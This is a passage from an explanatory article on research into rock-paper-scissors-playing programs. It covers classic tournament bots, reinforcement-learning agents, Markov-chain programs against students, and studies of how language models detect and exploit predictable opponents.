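RussRocker4, which came fourth in 1999, ranks only 29th by the combined score because it loses heavily to one opponent. Random play gains ten places when the worst loss is counted. Lanctot and colleagues acknowledge that giving average return and worst loss equal weight is a convention. Someone who expects mostly weak opponents should care more about average return.

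### How learning agents did

The researchers then tested agents that learn by reinforcement, repeating what has earned points. Most of these agents trained against a copy of themselves, which taught them little about exploiting opponents because neither copy had a lasting weakness. The best IMPALA agent, a type that uses a neural network with a memory, played close to equilibrium, averaging only 16 net wins per match with a worst loss of 9.

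Agents with short memories did much worse. One method, Q-learning, builds a table of the value of each move in each situation. With a memory of one round, it averaged −531 and lost almost every round to its worst opponent. With a memory of ten rounds, it averaged −0.5 and had a worst loss of 9, probably because most of the 3.5 billion possible situations were new to it, so that its play was close to random. (The paper gives this agent a combined score of +8.10, but its own figures imply −9.14.)

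When IMPALA trained against the bots themselves, it learned to exploit them and reached an average return of 220. To test whether this skill carried over to new opponents, the researchers trained it on 33 bots and tested it on the other ten, repeating this with 50 different sets of ten. The average return fell to between 120 and 130. An extra training task, guessing which bot the agent was facing, raised the return by roughly 11 to 16 points.

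The best learning agent, PopRL, trained sometimes against one of the 43 bots and sometimes against another PopRL agent, which could exploit any weakness it developed. It averaged 258, with a worst loss of 11, for a combined score of 247, just behind Iocaine Powder. But PopRL was tested against the same bots it had trained on, so it would probably score lower against new opponents.

A different approach learns during the match by minimising regret, which is how much less a program scores than the best simple plan, chosen in hindsight, would have scored. The table shows four versions of one such algorithm. It is designed to do well over every stretch of a match, so it suits opponents who change how they play.

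| What the algorithm learns from | Average return | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|
| The three moves, ignoring the last round | 67 | 35 |
| A separate record for each of 9 possible last rounds | 178 | 91 |
| A separate record for each of 81 possible last two rounds | 171 | 155 |
| One record, with six simple rules added to the three moves | 165 | 16 |

Remembering a second round made the algorithm easier to exploit without increasing its winnings, because 1,000 rounds provide only about 12 observations on average for each of the 81 records. The six rules were copying the opponent's last move, repeating the algorithm's own, and playing the move that beats or loses to either. Using these rules reduced winnings only slightly and removed most of the risk of being exploited, because every round gave evidence about all six.

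None of the learning agents matched the combined scores of Greenberg and Iocaine Powder. These results date from 2023 and are a poor guide to what newer agents could do. (The researchers also tested language models, the subject of the next section.)

### A program that beat most people

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, used a simpler version of the same idea against people. Their program combined several Markov chains, which here are counts of how often each move followed a given sequence of moves. A chain with a memory of two, for example, predicts the move that has most often followed the player's last two moves.

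In the experiment, 52 students each played 300 rounds for money, knowing their opponent was a program. For 41 of them, the program had five chains, with memories of one to five moves. Before each round, it chose the chain that would have scored best over the last five rounds. For the other 11, it had ten chains and compared their scores over the last ten rounds.

The program beat more than 95% of the students. It averaged about 37 net wins with five chains and 36 with ten, or roughly 0.12 per round. One student won 47 rounds and lost 198. The program's advantage came mostly from patterns in the order of the students' moves. On average, the students played rock 107 times, paper 96 and scissors 97, so always playing paper would have earned only about 10 net wins.

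For the 11 students who faced ten chains, the researchers also calculated what each chain would have scored alone.

| Memory of the chain (moves) | Average net wins in 300 rounds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25 |
| 2 | 40 |
| 3 | 45 |
| 4 | 48 |
| 5 | 38 |
| 6 | 33 |
| 7 | 27 |
| 8 | 10 |
| 9 | 7 |
| 10 | 20 |

People's moves evidently contain patterns that extend beyond the previous move. Wang and colleagues relate the better results of chains with memories of two to six moves to the limits of human short-term memory, which holds about seven items. But a shortage of data would also make chains with longer memories do worse. Four moves can form 81 sequences, so a typical one comes up three or four times in 300 rounds. Seven moves can form 2,187 sequences, most of which never occur in that many rounds. A chain with a long memory therefore has little data to learn from, even if the player has habits that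 span many moves.

The best memory length also varied between students, from one move to ten. Luck explains some of this variation, because it shifts a 300-round score by about 14 points up or down, and picking the highest of ten scores favours lucky ones.

Combining the chains helped less than the program's success suggests. The combined program got 36 net wins. Playing alone, the ten chains would have averaged 29, but each chain with a memory of two to five moves would have got more than 36, although the students might have played differently against a single chain. The likely problem is that ten rounds are too few to tell a good chain from a bad one. In that time, the four-move chain should finish about 1.3 points ahead of the eight-move chain, while luck moves each score by about 2.6 points. Iocaine Powder also uses longer records, so it doesn't rely on one such short window.

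### How far the ranking depends on who enters

Randolph Jones raised the main objection to this kind of evidence in a newsgroup discussion before the 1999 competition. He argued that any predictable program must lose to some other program, so the result would depend on which programs entered. Billings replied that the exact field would have "little bearing on the outcome". David desJardins then asked why, in that case, the organisers were adding weak programs.

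Billings was largely right about the leaders. Iocaine Powder won with and without the weak programs, and it came second among the 43 bots more than twenty years later. Greenberg's lead doesn't depend on the weakest bots either. If it had won every round against the bottom five, they would have contributed 116 points to its average of 288, and it would still average over 190 without them.

The ranking of the top programs can change when the field changes. The report that Boing Boing quotes called Iocaine Powder a worthy winner of the second competition before it had taken place. ICGA lists Iocaine Powder third in that competition, held in July 2000, behind Greenberg and Meminator. Greenberg extended Iocaine Powder's method with better history matching.

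No program is best against everyone. Only five bots do worse than Greenberg against every opponent, and each of the other 37 does at least as well as Greenberg against at least one opponent. RockBot, for example, loses 610 per match on average, yet always playing rock is the best response to R226Bot, which plays scissors 60% of the time. AntiFlatBot exploits one other planted program as fully as possible but finishes last overall.

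The scoring method also affects how well a strategy does. *rock paper scissors is not solved in practice* describes a strategy called Henny that plays very randomly and gains only a small advantage over weak opponents. A small advantage is enough when only matches won count. A program that averages 0.05 net wins per round wins about 97% of 1,000-round matches, almost as many as one that wins every round. In a contest that adds up net wins, the first program would score only a twentieth as much as the second.

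One way to avoid choosing the entrants is to include every possible program. In *Games between Programs*, Wolfram (2026) applies this idea to matching pennies, a two-move game in which one player wins if the moves match and the other wins if they differ. But a rock-paper-scissors field that contained every possible rule for choosing moves, each equally often, could not rank the players. After any sequence of moves, a third of the rules that fitted it would play rock next, a third paper and a third scissors. Past moves would not help predict the next one, so every player, including Greenberg, would average 0.

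Predicting an opponent's moves helps in real tournaments because programmers tend to choose similar rules. Lanctot and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the moves of 30 bots, then tested it on the other 13. It predicted 56% of their moves correctly, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

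## Language models against predictable opponents

The best tournament programs play well because their programmers knew which patterns to look for. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, mainly to predict text. These models play rock-paper-scissors only because a prompt describes the game and asks for a move. They have no built-in list of patterns to check, so to beat a predictable opponent they have to find the pattern in the record of the match.

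### The bots that people had faced

Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues had four language models play the same 15 bots that people had played in Brockbank and Vul's experiments. Seven of the bots follow a rule 90% of the time, and eight learn the player's habits. The models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's GPT 5.1 and GPT OSS 120B, a weaker model that anyone can download. Each model played 20 matches of 300 rounds against each bot.

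| Bots | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, GPT 5.1 | GPT OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four simple rules | Won 58–67% | Generally won more than people | Well above a third |
| Win-repeat and tie-repeat rules | Won about 40% | Clearly won more than people | About a third |
| Nine-case rule | About a third | About a third | About a third |
| The two hardest learning bots | Below a third | Slightly above a third | Below a third |

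The three stronger models neared their highest win rates much earlier in the match than people did. By the end, people were winning about as often as these models, so much of the models' advantage came from the early rounds. GPT OSS 120B won less as the match went on, perhaps because it handles long records badly.

The prompt gave the models an important advantage. Before every move, it listed all the earlier rounds and told the model to consider the opponent's strategy, whereas people had to remember the earlier rounds and spent only a couple of seconds on each move. But people knew that their opponent's strategy was fixed, which the prompt didn't mention. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues conclude that the strongest models show more sophisticated strategic thinking than humans. The results support the narrower claim that these models find patterns faster than people who play quickly and without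 notes.

The matches took place in November and December 2025, and stronger models have appeared since. The failure against the nine-case bot is therefore weak evidence about what current models can do.

### Programs that predict each player's moves

To find out how people and models differ, the researchers looked for short programs that predict each player's next move. They used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and builds on the ones that score best. A program scored well if it gave high probabilities to the moves players made and its code was simple. For each type of player, the researchers picked the simplest program that predicted almost as well as the best one.

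The program for Gemini 2.5 Flash gave that model's moves a typical probability of 0.491, compared with 0.333 for equilibrium play, so it accounted for much of the model's play but far from all of it.

Each program's two main parts are an opponent model, which keeps counts of the opponent's moves, and a table of values, which records how well the player's own moves have done.

| Player | What the opponent model tracks | Values in the table | Learns about moves not played |
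|---|---|---|---|
| People | Overall move frequencies | 27 | No |
| GPT OSS 120B | Overall move frequencies | 3 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | The next move after each of the opponent's moves | 27 | Yes |
| GPT 5.1 | The next move after each pair of the opponent's moves | 27 | Yes |

The opponent model in the human program would be nearly useless against a rule-following bot, because these bots tend to play all three shapes about equally often. People beat them anyway, and the program's table of values can explain how. The table holds a value for each of the three moves after each of the nine possible pairs of previous moves. If a bot usually copies the player's last move, paper tends to win after the player shows rock. Each win raises the value of playing paper after rock, so the program gradually learns the right reply without predicting the bot's moves.

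This resembles RELPH, the program that matched healthy people's progress against a computer that favoured paper. The human program is a little less precise because it looks up values using a recency-weighted average of the opponent's moves, not only the last move. The difference is small if the last move carries most of the weight.

Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues attribute the stronger language models' higher win rates to their larger opponent models. This is doubtful for the win-repeat and tie-repeat bots, where the language models gained most over people. Those bots respond to the last result, so a count based only on the bot's earlier moves can't represent either rule. A table with separate values for each pair of moves the two players could have made in the previous round is enough, because the pair determines the result, and the human program has a table of that size.

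Another difference in the programs could explain more simply why the models learned faster. After each round, the programs for the stronger models update the values of all three moves, using what the unchosen moves would have earned. The human program updates only the move played, so in a 300-round match each of its 27 values gets about 11 updates on average, compared with about 33 if every round updated all three moves. A direct test would be to remove each part from the programs in turn and measure how much worse they predict.

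Even a program that predicts well may not work the way the player does. The researchers say so themselves and treat the programs as hypotheses. There are three further reasons for caution:

- Many programs of different complexity predicted about equally well, so the choice of one depends partly on how much simplicity counts.
- The human program has a single set of parameters for everyone. People's results varied so widely that a program fitted to all of them may describe nobody well.
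- The language model that wrote the programs was told to act as an expert in behavioural game theory. It may have favoured ideas that are common in that field, such as opponent models and tables of values.

The researchers adapted an established type of hand-written model in which players also consider how the opponent is learning from them. AlphaEvolve's programs predicted every type of player better than this model did, although none of the programs includes this extra step of reasoning. This is some evidence against the view of Buergi and colleagues that most people reason several steps ahead, but the two studies used different opponents, and neither tested the other's model.

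The programs for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 each predicted the other two models almost as well as their own. Predictions were worse when the program for people was used on the models, or a model's program on people. Language models used as stand-ins for people in such games will therefore probably play differently.

### Finding the rule and applying it

A table of values can't separate failing to think of a rule from failing to use it. Cross and colleagues tested this with an agent called Hypothetical Minds, which put its guesses about the opponent into words. It used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and worked as follows:

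1. The language model read the record of the match and wrote down a guess about the bot's rule.
2. It used each of the five best guesses so far to predict the bot's next move.
3. After the round, the agent updated the value of each guess by recency weighting, with the latest result making up 30% of the new value. A correct prediction counted as +1 and a wrong one as −1.
4. If a guess had a value above 0.7, the agent used it to choose its reply. Otherwise it used its latest guess.

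A guess that starts at 0 passes the threshold after four correct predictions in a row. But one wrong prediction lowers any value to 0.4 or less, so even a correct guess falls below the threshold whenever the bot makes one of its random moves. It then needs at least two more correct predictions to pass again. This setting would suit an opponent who changes strategy between blocks, since the agent would start looking for a new rule after the first failure. The bots here never changed strategy, so the setting mostly caused false alarms.

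The agent won 74–77% of rounds against three of the four simple bots, more than people did. Against the bot that copies the player's last move, it won less than a third. It often guessed that this bot would play whatever beats the agent's own last move. After playing rock, for example, it would expect paper, choose scissors and lose to the bot's rock. The difficulty of a rule evidently depends on the language model. With Meta's Llama 3, the agent did well against the copying bot but performed only at chance against the two bots that base their moves on their own last move.

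Cross and colleagues then gave the agent different amounts of help.

| Help given | Win rates against the win-repeat and tie-repeat bots | Win rate against the copying bot |
|---|---|---|
| None | Modestly above a third | Below a third |
| An example of a similar rule | 47% and 58% | 38% |
| A hint about what to watch | 67% and 72% | 47% |
| The bot's actual rule | Over 80% | Over 80% |

The agent did almost as well when it had to pick the rule from a list of all seven. Tracking more than one guess at a time didn't help, and raising the randomness of the language model's output to vary the guesses lowered the agent's scores. The agent could usually test and apply the right rule, but it kept considering the wrong ones.

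The hints gave away much of the answer. The hint for the win-repeat and tie-repeat bots included definitions of the three ways a bot can change its move and an instruction to watch which one followed a win, a loss and a tie. The agent then had only three facts to find. Still, the improvement shows that much of the difficulty lay in thinking to separate the rounds by result.

The agent failed against the nine-case bot even with a full 352-word description of the bot's rule. A short computer program could apply that rule without error, so the difficulty is in working through the cases in words every round.

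GPT-4o without the surrounding agent did better than chance against only one of the bots. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1 later outperformed people against the win-repeat and tie-repeat bots without hints or such an agent. The difficulty in finding these rules was therefore a limit of an older model, and the agent's results alone can't explain why people find them hard.

### A habit that helps against one bot and hurts against another

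A model can beat a predictable bot without finding its pattern. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) tested six models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1. The models first played 50-round matches against one another and against copies of themselves.

A win usually earned 3 points, a tie 2 and a loss 1, but when rock met scissors, rock earned 4 and scissors 0. This moves the equilibrium to 1/4 rock, 1/2 paper and 1/4 scissors. Both models and people instead used the three shapes about equally often, which Zheng and colleagues treat as a departure from rational play. But the models were told only that a win was worth more than a tie and a tie more than a loss, so they would have had to work out the exact payoffs from the results.

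After a loss, many models switched more than 60% of the time to the shape that loses to their last move, and GPT-4o and o1 did so more than 70% of the time. If a player makes this switch 70% of the time and splits the rest evenly between the other two shapes, an opponent who knows this can average 0.55 net wins in each round after the player loses. Habits varied much more among people than among models.

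Each model then played three 50-round matches against each of the two bots from Zhang and colleagues' experiment, described earlier. The win-stay bot repeats a winning move and replaces a losing one with the shape that beats it. The lose-stay bot repeats a losing move and replaces a winning one with the shape that loses to it. Both bots follow their rule 80% of the time after a win or loss and choose at random after a tie.

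The table gives average net wins per match. A player who knew the rule would average about 30 against either bot.

| Player | Win-stay bot | Lose-stay bot |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.3 | −6.3 |
| o1 | 5.3 | −6.0 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Claude 3.7 | 6.0 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −3.7 | −5.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7.0 | −20.3 |
| Average of the models | 4.5 | −6.4 |
| People | 2.0 | 6.4 |

The models' habit after losses can explain why they beat the win-stay bot and lost to the lose-stay bot. Suppose a model plays rock, loses to paper and switches to scissors. The win-stay bot usually repeats paper, so the model wins. The lose-stay bot usually switches to rock, so the model loses again. The models barely adjusted this habit, so they could keep losing this way round after round.

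Luck alone would shift a three-match average by about 3.3 net wins, so most differences between individual models could be due to chance. The averages across all six models are more reliable, as are the results of GPT-4o against the win-stay bot and DeepSeek-R1 against the lose-stay bot. Writing out long chains of reasoning before answering evidently didn't keep DeepSeek-R1 from doing poorly against that bot.

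### Predicting the next move instead of choosing one

A language model is trained to continue sequences, so it can also be used to predict an opponent's next move. Lanctot and colleagues tried this against their 43 tournament bots with Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model. The prompt contains the recent moves, the model predicts the opponent's next one, and a line of code plays the shape that beats it. Hennes, Li and colleagues repeated the test in *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) with Gemma 3, a family of downloadable Google models. The table shows average net wins per 1,000 rounds for the smallest and largest versions they used, with 270 million and 27 billion parameters.

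| Opponent | Gemma 3, 270 million | Gemma 3, 27 billion | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| RockBot | 998 | 995 | 1,000 |
| RotateBot | 978 | 998 | 1,000 |
| R226Bot (60% scissors) | 197 | 392 | 400 |
| SwitchBot | 182 | 226 | 500 |
| Iocaine Powder | −80 | −36 | – |
| Average over all 43 bots | 167 | 193 | – |

Even the smallest model, tiny by current standards, almost always beat RotateBot without being told to think about strategy or needing to put the rule into words. Against the biased R226Bot, the larger model earned 98% of what a best response would. Both models did much worse against SwitchBot, even though its only rule is never to repeat a move.

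The method gives no protection against an opponent who also predicts the player. The larger model lost slightly to Iocaine Powder and Greenberg, and its worst result was an average loss of 67.

Predicting a move from a complete record is easier than naming the strategy behind it. In *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, the record of a match and a list of possible strategies, then asked which strategy each player was using. The list held 16 sets of move frequencies, such as 50/25/25, and three simple rules based on the opponent's last move. Every model except GPT-5 was significantly worse at recognising the rules than the frequencies.

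Increasing the records from 100 rounds to 1,000 generally lowered accuracy, even though longer records should have made the task easier. A standard statistical method that picks the strategy most likely to produce the record was right every time, even with 100 rounds. This is surprising because in 100 independent draws, a 50/25/25 player's record would look more like 50/33/17 or 50/17/33 about a fifth of the time. The perfect score doesn't affect the main finding, since chance can't explain why accuracy fell as the evidence grew.

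When the same researchers asked only for the next move and supplied the true record each time, DeepSeek's reasoning model was right 93% of the time, GPT-5 83%, and GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, 54%. The stronger models can therefore apply a simple rule quite well from one round to the next.

If there is no pattern to find, a player can fall back on equilibrium play, but language models may be bad at that too. *Failure to Mix* (2025) reports that models could work out the correct mixed strategy for an uneven version of matching pennies but didn't choose their moves in those proportions. A model that can run code could avoid the problem by using a random number generator to draw its moves.

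### Programs written by a language model

Running code can also help models exploit opponents. Hennes and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to write complete programs for playing 1,000-round matches. They started with one simple program. At each of 20 steps, they calculated an equilibrium mixture of the programs written so far, and the model wrote a new program to beat that mixture. In one version, the model could revise a losing program up to ten times. In another, AlphaEvolve searched for improvements.

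The table compares the final mixtures with other methods on the 43 tournament bots, using the measures from the previous section.

| Method | Average return | Worst loss | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288 | 4 | 285 |
| Chinchilla predicting each move | 201 | 46 | 155 |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion) predicting each move | 193 | 67 | 126 |
| Written programs, revised if losing | 160 | 38 | 122 |
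| Written programs, improved by AlphaEvolve | 51 | 25 | 25 |
| Written programs, no information on opponents | 135 | 614 | −479 |

AlphaEvolve was the more powerful search, but its programs won least from the tournament bots. As the process went on, weak programs dropped out of the mixture, so a new program gained little by learning to exploit them. The search rewarded safety against strong opponents, which brought the results closer to those of equilibrium play. Programs written without information about opponents won far more on average but lost heavily to at least one bot.

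The best single program averaged 238, which would rank between second and third in the original tournament. This average somewhat overstates the program's strength, because the researchers chose it from many programs based on results against the same bots. The program combines 32 ways of predicting the opponent and weights each by the fifth power of its recent score, so one with a score 50% higher than another gets about 7.6 times the weight. It also estimates how the opponent is predicting the program's moves and tries to reason one step further.

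This design is close to Iocaine Powder's, and Hennes and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini's training data probably included strategies for the game. The program may therefore come more from earlier programmers' work than from anything the model discovered. It is still more practical than asking a language model for every move, because the finished program needs no requests during a match instead of 1,000.
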